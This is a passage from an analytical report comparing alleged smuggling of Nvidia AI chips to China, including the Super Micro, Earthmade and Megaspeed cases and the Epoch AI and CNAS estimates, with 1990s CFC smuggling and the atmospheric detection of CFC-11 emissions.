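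The Super Micro case is much larger and less settled. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, from its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use, and that a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. According to prosecutors, the company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

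The larger figure is the value of everything the company bought, though people often quote it as the amount smuggled. The smaller figure covers only about three weeks, so the amount smuggled could lie anywhere between the two. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the company was Thai and that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

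Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His four counts cover conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The plea settles Sun's own guilt and makes the prosecution's account more credible, but it doesn't establish Liaw's guilt. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to begin on 2 November, and no verdict had been reported by early December. Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) says the company is not a defendant, and the company later added that its current senior leaders had known nothing of the scheme.

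Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California, faces three charges over more than $300 million of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors say he told manufacturers the servers were for users in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight companies there to send them to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) adds that the alleged customers included the Chinese government and that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in 2024.

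The $170 million in the Thai case is the price of an October 2023 order for 750 servers, 600 of them with controlled chips, according to Townhall's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged in $170M Scheme* (2026), an account on a partisan website that follows the court documents closely. One defendant signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China and later paid over $20 million towards them. The three men are charged with seeking the servers for China, which does not establish that the servers arrived there.

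In the smaller Janford case, prosecutors say the four defendants used a front company, Janford Realtor, to buy chips and send at least 50 H200s and several batches of H100s to China (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*).

The headline values for Gatekeeper, Super Micro, Earthmade and the Thai order add up to about $3.1 billion. The amounts that prosecutors specifically say reached China add up to about $860 million. The lower total is surely incomplete, but the higher one includes orders, purchases and attempted exports as well as chips that arrived.

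Sentences in AI chip cases are still rare. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). Lui and Yuan each face up to 20 years. If judges continue to sentence well below the maximum, the chip cases may resemble the CFC cases, where deterrence depended more on the number of convictions than on long prison terms.

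The November statement also claims that the Commerce Department's financial penalties are 18 times what they were under the Biden administration. That figure covers all kinds of export-control cases, so it does not measure enforcement against chip smugglers.

### What the smugglers lied about

Four kinds of deception account for nearly everything in these cases:

| Deception | CFCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
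| False identity of the goods | New gas sold as recycled, or labelled as a legal refrigerant | Nvidia chips relabelled with an invented brand and declared as ordinary computer parts |
| False destination | Latin America or the Caribbean on paper, Florida in fact | Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand on paper, China in fact |
| False buyer | Seldom important | A company that orders servers as if for its own use |
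| Staged inspection | Legal cylinders placed in front of contraband in a container | Non-working replicas in a warehouse |

CFC smugglers mostly lied about what the gas was, because import bans depended on that. A customs officer in Rotterdam who found newly made CFC-12 didn't need to know who would use it, because it was forbidden. The American chip rules depend on who will receive the chips and where, so most of the chip defendants ordered Nvidia servers openly and lied about the customer.

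The first leg of such a journey can look lawful. The kind of hardware that Lui allegedly shipped needed no licence for Malaysia or Singapore, so an officer who opened the boxes in Los Angeles would have found what the papers described. Gatekeeper is the exception, because the alleged smugglers were preparing the relabelled chips for export from the United States to China and Hong Kong, and accurate labels would have exposed the alleged smugglers.

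Testing goods at the port worked against CFC smuggling but would be less useful for chips. Testing a cylinder could prove an importer wrong on the spot, as in 2003, when Philippine officials intercepted 15 tonnes of CFC-12 labelled as HFC-134a. Testing a chip at the port would usually confirm something that nobody disputes. Checks on chips have to come later, to establish whether the machines are still where the buyer said they would be.

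Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants prepared for those checks by keeping thousands of dummy servers ready for inspection after the real ones had gone to China. Some of the dummies allegedly stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and some appeared again for a Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the December inspection, Sun and another broker allegedly put serial-number labels on the dummies. Prosecutors also accuse Sun of lying to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

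The nearest CFC equivalent was much simpler. In another Philippine seizure in 2003, officials found 31 tonnes of contraband behind a layer of legal gas near the container doors. Those smugglers had to get past one brief look by a customs officer, while a chip smuggler may have to satisfy visitors months after the sale. Later visits give enforcers more chances, but only if inspectors test something that a replica can't imitate. Replicas can pass an inspection that only counts boxes and reads labels, but running machines would have been harder to fake.

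### Which schemes reach a court

Cases are a poor sample of smuggling because careful smugglers are less likely to appear in them. Several people in these cases made careless mistakes. Taifun delivered "German" gas in cylinders with Chinese markings. In the Thai case, an alleged conspirator asked the seller to copy in a colleague whose company was based in China. Security cameras filmed people preparing the dummy servers. According to Lui's indictment, one of his associates wrote to a Malaysian government official that 27 servers bought for Malaysia had all gone to China.

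The smugglers in these cases may be more careless than most, because a reseller who keeps his orders small, avoids email and has a plausible data centre to show visitors may never attract attention. Large schemes are also more likely to be discovered, since they involve more people and payments, and a prosecutor with limited staff will prefer a $300 million case to a $3 million one. The record is therefore not enough to determine whether most smuggled chips move in a few big operations or in many small ones.

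Location also distorts the sample. Hsu, Lui and Liaw all lived in the United States, where agents could arrest them, while Chang has so far avoided arrest. If a scheme were run entirely from Asia, American prosecutors might have evidence but nobody to put on trial. Taiwan's indictments help fill this gap, but only for people and companies its courts can reach.

Prosecutions also come long after the smuggling. Prosecutors say the Thai conspiracy began in May 2023, and they charged the defendants almost three years later. Lui's alleged shipments were in 2023 and 2024, and he was free until October 2026. The wave of cases in 2026 is therefore mainly evidence about smuggling in earlier years. More prosecutions could mean that smuggling has increased or that agencies have put more effort into old cases, and we can't tell which from the number of defendants.

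Even so, cases are enough to establish that smuggling happens, and Nvidia was slow to accept this. In 2025 the company maintained that there was no evidence of diversion. That November, after the Janford charges, its spokesman John Rizzo called smuggling "extremely difficult and risky", as Maruccia reports, and described Nvidia's controls as rigorous. Hsu had already admitted to smuggling when BIS officials testified in 2026 that it was happening.

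Nvidia may have been truthful about its own records, but those records may stop before the sale that diverts the chips. A lack of evidence at Nvidia would then do little to show that nothing is wrong, particularly since the company earns money on every chip, including those a later buyer smuggles. Taiwanese prosecutors have since indicted an Nvidia manager.

### Who gives smugglers away

The clearest example of a tip from within the trade came from the Belgian company that reported Taifun. It believed it had bought lawful recycled gas, and it stood to lose money and reputation if the gas was contraband. Honest customers like this had good reason to inform CFC enforcers, and testing a sample gave them proof.

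Chip enforcers can't expect the same help. The final buyer in China usually knows the server came in without an American licence, wants it anyway and breaks no Chinese law by buying it. Tips are more likely to come from staff earlier in the supply chain, at server builders, distributors, freight companies and warehouses.

Such people do seem to notice suspicious details. In January 2024 the seller in the Thai case wrote in an email that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the list of recipients, and pointed out that one of the men worked for a firm in China. It is unclear from the public account whether the seller then alerted the government. Lui's associate told an official in writing the destination of the 27 servers, though it is also unclear why.

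In other cases the authorities relied on undercover agents or their own monitoring. An undercover agent watched workers relabel chips in a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy News. The Department of Justice says the Commerce Department's monitoring started the inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that had not been charged by mid-November 2026. In the CFC trade, a broker's remark to undercover investigators in Singapore in 2003 led US authorities to stop licensing imports of "recycled" CFCs from South Africa.

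It is therefore hard to estimate how often insiders start a case. Among the large cases, only Taifun is documented as having started with a tip. Agencies have good reason to hide their informants, so the real share could be much higher, but the public record doesn't prove it.

The better argument for paying whistleblowers is that these schemes involved many people. The Super Micro scheme, as prosecutors describe it, required executives at the buying company, several brokers, a logistics firm and a supplier of thousands of replicas. Gatekeeper needed hired inspectors and warehouse workers. Many of these people would have known enough to be useful to investigators and earned little from the schemes.

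The Taiwanese figures give a rough idea of the profits a reward would have to compete with. If the nine defendants had divided the alleged $21.2 million profit equally, each would have received about $2.4 million. A reward of 10% of the 74 servers' value would have been about $4 million. The organisers probably kept most of the profit, so a much smaller reward might have tempted a junior participant.

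Governments often pay whistleblowers a share of the fines they collect, but prosecutors described Hao Global as a shell company with almost no assets, and fining such a firm may bring in nothing. A reward fund for chip cases would need another source of money, such as the value of seized servers or penalties on larger companies. Informants outside the United States would also need protection from dismissal or prosecution at home, which the US government can't promise without help from their own governments. And if the reward rises with the size of the scheme, an insider gains by letting it grow before reporting it. Paying only the first person to come forward would reduce the incentive to wait, because a colleague might report the scheme first.

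## What trade records and volume estimates show

Unlike court cases, which cover only the smuggling that somebody noticed, trade records include shipments that nobody has questioned. A large discrepancy in them can therefore point to smuggling before there is a suspect.

Mirror statistics compare the exporting country's figures for a trade with the importing country's. The two disagree if a trader misdeclares the goods at one end only. Clark and Newman heard that three importers in Pakistan had declared full tankers of CFC-12 from Greece, Italy and Spain as partly filled, which let them exceed their quotas by up to 60%. If the exporters declared full loads, European export figures would have exceeded Pakistan's import figures, and comparing them might have exposed the fraud.

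Another test compares imports with plausible use:

unexplained amount = imports − use − recorded exports − growth in stocks

This requires a rough independent estimate of how much the buyer could use. But it can reveal goods that were diverted after both countries recorded them honestly, which mirror statistics would miss. The best-documented CFC example and the best-known chip example are both of this kind.

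### Nepal's surplus refrigerant

Nepal has no coast, so its imports often land at Indian ports such as Calcutta. Around 2000, Indian customs sealed the containers at the port, trucks took them to the border, and Nepali officials broke the seals and inspected the goods on the other side. CFCs could enter Nepal this way with a low tax and almost no import controls.

Between January 1999 and June 2000, Nepal imported more than 422 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances. Clark and Newman estimated that the country used about 50 tonnes a year, or 75 tonnes over the eighteen months. That leaves about 347 tonnes unexplained, more than 80% of the total. Importers might have been stockpiling, but the excess was nearly seven years' supply. Investigators who visited the border in February 2000 watched traders take cylinders back to India.

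The transit papers also showed who was involved. A French manufacturer that shipped from Spain through Dubai or Singapore appeared repeatedly. Clark and Newman linked most of the Nepali importers to a single broker. Another importer made water tanks, which requires no CFCs. An official could have questioned that order without knowing Nepal's total consumption, just as a chip seller could have asked why a company called Janford Realtor wanted H200s.

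The estimate of 880 tonnes smuggled into India over roughly the same period covers all routes. If Nepal's surplus was about 350 tonnes, at most 40% of that total can have come through Nepal. Some of the rest came through Bangladesh, and some came directly into Indian ports and inland depots under false declarations. Clark and Newman end the period in March 2000, while the Environmental Investigation Agency's later account ends it in mid-2000, and neither explains how the estimate was made. The 422-tonne figure is more reliable because it comes from import records.

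Bank records gave an even earlier warning. In February 2001, Nepal's cabinet approved a licensing system that limited imports to 26 tonnes for the year. In the week before the government published the rules, traders opened letters of credit (a bank's promise to pay a foreign seller) for 368 tonnes, 14 times the limit and more than the country planned to import over the next ten years.

Stewart reports in the Nepali Times that customs officers seized 74 tons of CFC-12 at the border that year. Nepal's delegates then spent almost three years persuading the Montreal Protocol's secretariat that the shipment had come in illegally, according to another report in the paper. This mattered because, under the Protocol, a country's consumption is its production plus its imports minus its exports. Gas that is recorded as an import but then smuggled out therefore counts as consumption in the transit country,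 and may put that country in breach of its own limits.

Official consumption figures are therefore also a poor measure of plausible use, since they already include the smuggled goods. In Bangladesh, the way limits were set may even have encouraged excess imports. The country imported 181 tonnes in 1994 and 832 tonnes in 1997 (both weighted by each substance's damage to ozone), and its average for 1995–97 became the baseline for its later limits. Clark and Newman argue that the inflated baseline created a surplus for the black market. Officials who judged a chip buyer's orders by its previous orders would make the same mistake, because a smuggler whose first orders were large would look normal.

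### Comparing records from both ends

Comparisons between exporters' and importers' records have worked best on individual shipments. In 2010, Russian officials seized 39 tonnes of supposedly recycled CFCs from China at St Petersburg, and the Chinese authorities confirmed that they had issued no export licence for such gas (Environmental Investigation Agency, *Tracing suspicious shipments of ozone-depleting Substances*, slides, 2012). More than 600 tonnes of "recycled" CFCs had gone from China to Russia in 2007 and 2008, so checking with China earlier might have exposed a much larger trade.

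Two agencies in the same country can also compare records. The slides list a comparison of Environmental Protection Agency and customs data in the case of Kroy, a Miami company that illegally imported 418 tonnes of HCFC-22 between 2007 and 2009. Kroy declared the gas as legal HFCs and routed it through the Dominican Republic.

National totals are harder to interpret. In the late 1990s, customs data showed rising imports of HCFCs from China to Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands, although European factories could still make HCFCs. The Environmental Investigation Agency linked this to smugglers labelling CFC-12 as HCFC-22. Its undercover work supports that reading, but imports of cheap, genuine HCFC-22 from China would have produced the same rise.

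The size of the later HCFC-22 trade made the problem worse. Use in developing countries grew by 44,610 tonnes, or 11%, between 2011 and 2012, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New Trends in ODS Smuggling* (2014), which implies a total of about 450,000 tonnes. The 2012 slides put illegal trade in the Asia-Pacific region at up to 12,000 tonnes a year. Even if all of this had been HCFC-22, it would have equalled less than 3% of developing countries' use. An analyst comparing China's exports with its partners' imports would need figures accurate to within a few per cent to detect the illegal trade.

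Honestly reported figures often disagree by more than that. If a cargo leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter and importer record it in different years. An exporter may record the first port of call as the destination, while the final buyer records the country where the gas was made. Dubai re-exported more than 60% of the CFCs it imported around 2000, some legally and some illegally, so figures for trade with Dubai were a poor guide to where the gas ended up. HCFC-22 is also a raw material for plastics such as PTFE, and one country may count those shipments with refrigerants while its trading partner counts them separately.

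A 2006 study for the Protocol's members recommended cross-checking all imports and exports, by country and by shipment. Members supported much of the study in principle the following year but never implemented most of its recommendations.

Mirror statistics have played little part in the chip debate so far, and neither of the two main estimates of chip smuggling relies on them. They are hard to use for chips because customs codes put AI servers in the same category as ordinary computers, and because sellers often bill in one country and deliver in another.

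### Megaspeed's missing processors

The chip case most like Nepal's involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power. It began in 2023, when the Chinese gaming company 7Road split off its overseas business. Thairath Online reports that within three years it became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. The investigation also reported that Nvidia checked the company's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors. The difference is about 50,000 processors, or 37% of the imports, which would be worth about $1.7 billion at the average import price.

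ABS News Service's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), a repost of a New York Times investigation, gives a smaller total from an earlier search, nearly $2 billion of purchases by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, based on records from a trade data company. Bloomberg's count covered a longer period and probably more countries. The import total is therefore a minimum that depends on which records the reporters could get, and a higher total would widen the gap.

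Smuggling is not the only possible explanation for the gap:

- Some chips may have been in storage. A letter from Senator Cotton's office mentions a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still in boxes, and a count of servers and racks could miss these.
- Megaspeed may have bought more than it could install. It made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when an American permit system for the region was due to start, according to Crypto News Navigator. Any company would have had a reason to stock up before that date.
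- The two counts may not cover the same period, so deliveries after Nvidia's visits would appear as missing.
- Megaspeed may have sold or moved some machines to another lawful user.

Megaspeed could rule most of these possibilities in or out by showing investigators the machines or records of their sale. The company says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. In October 2025, an Nvidia spokesman said its staff had visited several times, had found no evidence of diversion and had seen "a small commercial cloud". That description is odd for a company with billions of dollars of hardware, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it by then.

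The Commerce and Justice departments gave the official history in a statement on 17 November 2026, which MeriTalk summarises. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's site with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed an executive, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

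Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about the servers, but its authorities did not find enough evidence to charge the executive. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* quotes Prime Minister Lawrence Wong saying the chips "did not even enter Singapore". A Singaporean company had bought them, but they went to other countries. Singapore's import statistics could therefore be accurate without including any of this trade.

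On 23 November 2026, the US government added Megaspeed to the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members need a licence to receive American technology. It also added six other firms, including a Singaporean unit of Alibaba. The official notice cites a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. BIS can make this judgement about risk without proving that any chips reached China. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Alibaba calls the listing "erroneous" and denies that its unit ever diverted restricted chips. The Justice Department had not charged Megaspeed by late November and was still investigating at the start of December.

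Megaspeed's case differs from that of the Nepali importers because a data centre in Malaysia can serve customers in China over the internet, whereas Nepal could not lawfully use 350 tonnes of refrigerant on India's behalf. Megaspeed rented much of its hardware to Alibaba, and Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. American law generally allowed such rentals until the rule of November 2026. Malaysia could therefore import far more chips than its own companies needed without anyone smuggling them.

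The power and space available at a buyer's sites set a better limit on its plausible use, as in the Taiwanese case. American prosecutors make the same argument against the Super Micro defendants, saying the buyer had no capacity to store or use what it ordered.

### Chips in Chinese government records

Investigators can also start with the buyers. For *Covert Compute*, C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that works from public records, searched for restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese government documents, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data.

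The government documents showed that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often single lines in large contracts for many kinds of equipment, and the sellers were often regional firms with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. The trade data showed that 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

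These amounts are small. At the average price in the university contracts, about $30,000 per chip, the shipments held about 450 chips. Adding the universities' 56 gives about 500, or 0.3% of the 157,000 chips in Epoch's list of alleged diversions. C4ADS says that its count is almost certainly too low, since it includes only chips named explicitly in the documents. Such a search would miss servers that a smuggler declared as ordinary computer parts.

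Procurement documents also have limits as proof. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet from the same project, includes a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800 chips and ten gaming cards. The university had not yet awarded the contract, so the tender shows only what it wanted to buy. A state telecommunications institute did award a contract in 2025, for four A100s. The United States has restricted that chip since October 2022, but the contract doesn't show when the chips entered China. Some may have arrived lawfully before the controls.

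Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies. This evidence is still valuable because many of the notices openly named the Nvidia product and appeared on official military procurement sites. However, private companies don't have to publish tenders, so this method misses them, and they are probably the largest buyers. Chinese agencies could also stop naming the chips once they realise that outsiders are reading the notices.

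C4ADS also examined Megaspeed's ownership and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. If Megaspeed is shown to have a Chinese parent company, the original sales could be unlawful regardless of whether the missing chips are found.

### How Epoch estimates the total

Records and court cases cover only detected smuggling. To estimate the rest, Epoch AI combined two separate counts, one of chips leaving lawful supply chains and one of chips on sale in China.

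The diversion count starts with allegations from 2024 and 2025 that add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro accounts for 141,000 and Megaspeed for 111,000, together nearly 90% of the total. Epoch then allows for chips that never reached China by assuming that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers got there, along with anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing processors. It also discounts for inaccurate reporting, using a median accuracy of 80%.

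Finally, Epoch divides by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to light:

total = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch's main text gives a median detection rate of 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, while a note gives a median of 24.5% and a range of 10% to 60%. The calculation here uses the main text's figures.

Epoch's model repeatedly draws random values for each input, but a simpler calculation shows which inputs affect the result most. The midpoints for the two big cases are 106,000 H100-equivalents for Super Micro and 55,000 for Megaspeed. The smaller cases add about 30,000. Multiplying the total by 80% to adjust for accuracy gives about 153,000.

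| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is right | Total after these discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch's own diversion estimate has a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate produces almost the same range in the discounted column, so most of the uncertainty comes from that assumption.

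The assumption rests on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which Epoch cites detection rates of about 25% and 33%. As a rough comparison, the Florida shipper accounted for an estimated 20% to 40% of American CFC smuggling in 1994–95, which is in line with Epoch's median. But this is only one case, and the official estimate of total smuggling may have been wrong.

Dividing by a low detection rate also magnifies any mistake in the list. At a 25% detection rate, the simple calculation gives a national estimate of about 430,000 H100-equivalents if Megaspeed diverted nothing and 790,000 if it diverted all the missing processors. The difference of some 360,000, which comes from an unresolved investigation into one company, is more than three times the number of H100-equivalents in dispute.

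For the resale count, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, partly because the Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times nearly 100 shops. It also assumes that a typical seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and allows for larger sellers during the restriction on Nvidia's H20 in 2025. It then adds chips that bypass the open market, assuming that about 82% go through intermediaries.

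The logarithmic midpoints of the ranges give about 75 sellers with 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 chips. Dividing by 82% raises this to about 144,000 for 2024. This estimate depends heavily on what sellers told reporters, and several sellers may have been advertising the same stock.

The resale count has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch averages the two counts, giving more weight to the diversion count, and gets a median of 660,000 with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is closer to the resale median, even though the resale count has less weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging random draws from them pushes the median up.

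Averaging the two counts also narrows the interval, which is reasonable only if they tend to be wrong for different reasons. But the counts partly overlap. Five of the alleged smugglers appear in both lists, and Super Micro servers were common among the sellers that the Financial Times investigated. The published interval is probably too narrow.

If China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, smuggled chips made up about a fifth of its total at the bottom of the interval, just over a third at the median and more than half at the top. There is a reasonable case for spending more on enforcement at any of these shares, but only the higher ones would mean that the controls had largely failed.

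### The earlier estimate for 2024

A year earlier, CNAS had used a model to make a similar estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It considered two routes: shell companies that buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, and real cloud companies that act as fronts, buying in bulk from manufacturers and sending part of the order to China. The second route closely matches what investigators later suspected of Megaspeed.

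Epoch's figure for 2024 is 169,000 chips, which is fairly close to the CNAS estimate. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because Epoch took its method for counting sellers, and some of its numbers, from CNAS. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, but also started from the CNAS figure.

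Counting chips understates how much smuggled computing power grew. Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000. Their total computing power tripled by its estimate, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers had moved to more powerful models.

### How the CFC estimates compare

The CFC estimates look simpler, mainly because their sources explain less:

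| Trade | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 into the United States, 1994–95 | 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes | US authorities, no method given |
| CFCs into Europe, mid-1990s | 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year | Industry analysts, no method given |
| ODS worldwide, mid-1990s | 20,000 tonnes a year | Clark and Newman, no method given |
| CFCs worldwide, late 1990s | 40,000 tonnes a year, about 20% of trade | Environmental Investigation Agency slides, no method given |
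| AI chips into China, 2024 | 140,000 chips | CNAS model |
| AI chips into China, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | Epoch model |

If the American CFC total was spread evenly over two years, adding it to the European figure gives about 14,000 to 28,000 tonnes a year, which is consistent with the worldwide figure of 20,000 tonnes. However, gas that passed through Europe on its way to Florida may be counted in both the American and European figures.

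The two estimates of worldwide smuggling are harder to reconcile. Clark and Newman describe 20,000 tonnes as just over 12% of world production, which implies production of about 165,000 tonnes. According to the slides, 40,000 tonnes was smuggled a few years later, or 20% of world trade, which implies trade of 200,000 tonnes. Trade can exceed production if the same gas crosses several borders, but a doubling of smuggling would be surprising, since Clark and Newman thought it was declining in both the United States and Europe. The well-known 20% figure is best treated as an informed guess.

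Even the amounts that officials have caught are uncertain. Between 2002 and early 2023, governments told the Protocol's secretariat about 559 cases of illegal trade in controlled substances, totalling about 1,781 tonnes. The Environmental Investigation Agency found public reports of 638 seizures over the same period, totalling 5,866 tonnes, more than three times as much. Reporting to the secretariat was voluntary, and governments may have reported only fully proven cases.

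Readers can at least adjust the chip estimates. For example, someone who thinks investigators find half of all diversion can put 50% into Epoch's formula and get a lower total. Adjusting the American estimate for 1994–95 in this way would require knowing what went into it.

### What a discrepancy can prove

Trade records are good evidence that goods arrived somewhere, but poor evidence of what happened next. In March 2025, Singapore's law minister faced this problem in a separate case, over servers that had gone to Malaysia and probably contained Nvidia chips. He said the authorities did not know for certain whether Malaysia was the final destination, and Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States for help (Fortune, 2025).

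A suspicious route can also be lawful. Most of the chips that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary bought came from the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Legal experts told the New York Times that Inspur's subsidiary could buy Nvidia chips freely because it was based in California and recorded its sales as an American company. Asia Times describes this as a loophole in the Entity List rules. An analyst who counted every shipment linked to a blacklisted firm as contraband would have overstated smuggling by a wide margin.

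Matching trade records don't rule out smuggling either. Even if Nepal's recorded imports had exactly matched exports from Europe and Dubai, most of the gas would still have gone to India.

A larger discrepancy is stronger evidence of smuggling. Nepal imported more than five times what it used, so no plausible error in the estimate of 50 tonnes could explain the surplus. Megaspeed imported about 1.6 times what Nvidia catalogued, and a few warehouses of unopened boxes could account for much of the difference. That gap is enough to justify an inspection, and perhaps a halt to further sales in the meantime, but a criminal court would need evidence of where the processors went.

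## What can be detected from a distance

Trade records depend on what traders and officials write down, but CFCs can also be measured without anyone's cooperation because they eventually escape into the air and stay there for decades. In 2018 scientists used air measurements to show that somebody was probably still making CFC-11, a relative of CFC-12 used mostly in insulating foam, years after the worldwide ban on production took effect in 2010. AI chips give off nothing comparable, although the large data centres that house them are hard to hide.

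### From concentration to emissions

Two networks of stations track CFC-11 around the world, one run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and the other by an international group called AGAGE. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021) lists 20 sites between the Canadian Arctic and the South Pole. Some analyse the air on the spot, as often as every hour, while others fill flasks once a week for a central laboratory. Air trapped in polar snow before the CFC industry began contains no measurable CFC-11, so volcanoes and other natural sources can't account for the gas.

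Stations measure concentration, and scientists have to work out emissions from it. They use a simple balance:

emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed

Ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere slowly destroys CFC-11, which has an average lifetime of about 52 years, with an uncertainty range of 43 to 67 years.

CFC-11 emissions can be roughly estimated from how the gas's concentration in the air changes. In 2017 the air held about 229 parts per trillion of CFC-11. One part per trillion corresponds to about 22,600 tonnes, so the total was around 5.2 million tonnes. At the 57.5-year lifetime used in the 2018 discovery paper, about 90,000 tonnes broke down each year. But the amount in the air was falling by only 1.1 parts per trillion, or 25,000 tonnes, a year, so new emissions must have added about 65,000 tonnes a year.

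Assuming a lifetime of 52 years would raise the estimate to about 75,000 tonnes, so the level of emissions is uncertain. The estimated change between periods is more reliable because an error in the lifetime shifts both estimates by a similar amount.

### The rise after 2012

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then only about half as fast. They calculated that emissions rose by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, from an average of 54,000 in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

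They considered three innocent explanations:

- Changes in air circulation could have slowed the destruction of the gas. Computer simulations suggested that this might account for up to half of the apparent rise. It could not explain why the concentration in the northern hemisphere, where most factories are, had pulled further ahead of the southern one.
- Old foam and equipment could have been leaking faster. These "banks" held about 1.4 million tonnes in 2008, but the share escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years.
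- Factories could have made CFC-11 by accident while producing other chemicals. Montzka and colleagues expected the amounts to be small, and expected factories to capture most of the gas.

That left new, unreported production as the most likely cause. Measurements from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia. Every autumn since 2009, levels of HCFC-22 and an industrial solvent had risen and fallen together at the observatory as polluted air arrived from the region. CFC-11 began to follow the same pattern only after 2012.

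### Finding the region and the factories

Hawaii is too far from Asia for a precise map of emissions. Gosan, on the South Korean island of Jeju, about 500 km north-east of Shanghai, was a better site. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia*, a study of another gas, reports that the Gosan station has taken measurements about every two hours since 2008 and that the prevailing wind there comes from the north-west.

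When wind carries polluted air to a monitoring station, the CFC concentration there jumps above the background level. Scientists use weather data to simulate where that air had been over the previous days. One jump narrows the source only to a broad strip, but the wind changes direction, so hundreds of jumps give overlapping strips. Scientists then compute the map of emissions that best fits all the measurements.

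Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced increased emissions to eastern China using data from Gosan and the Japanese island of Hateruma. According to the researchers' article in Dialogue Earth, *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, emissions from the region were around 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than before, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei. This explained 40% to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, because few other regions have stations close enough downwind.

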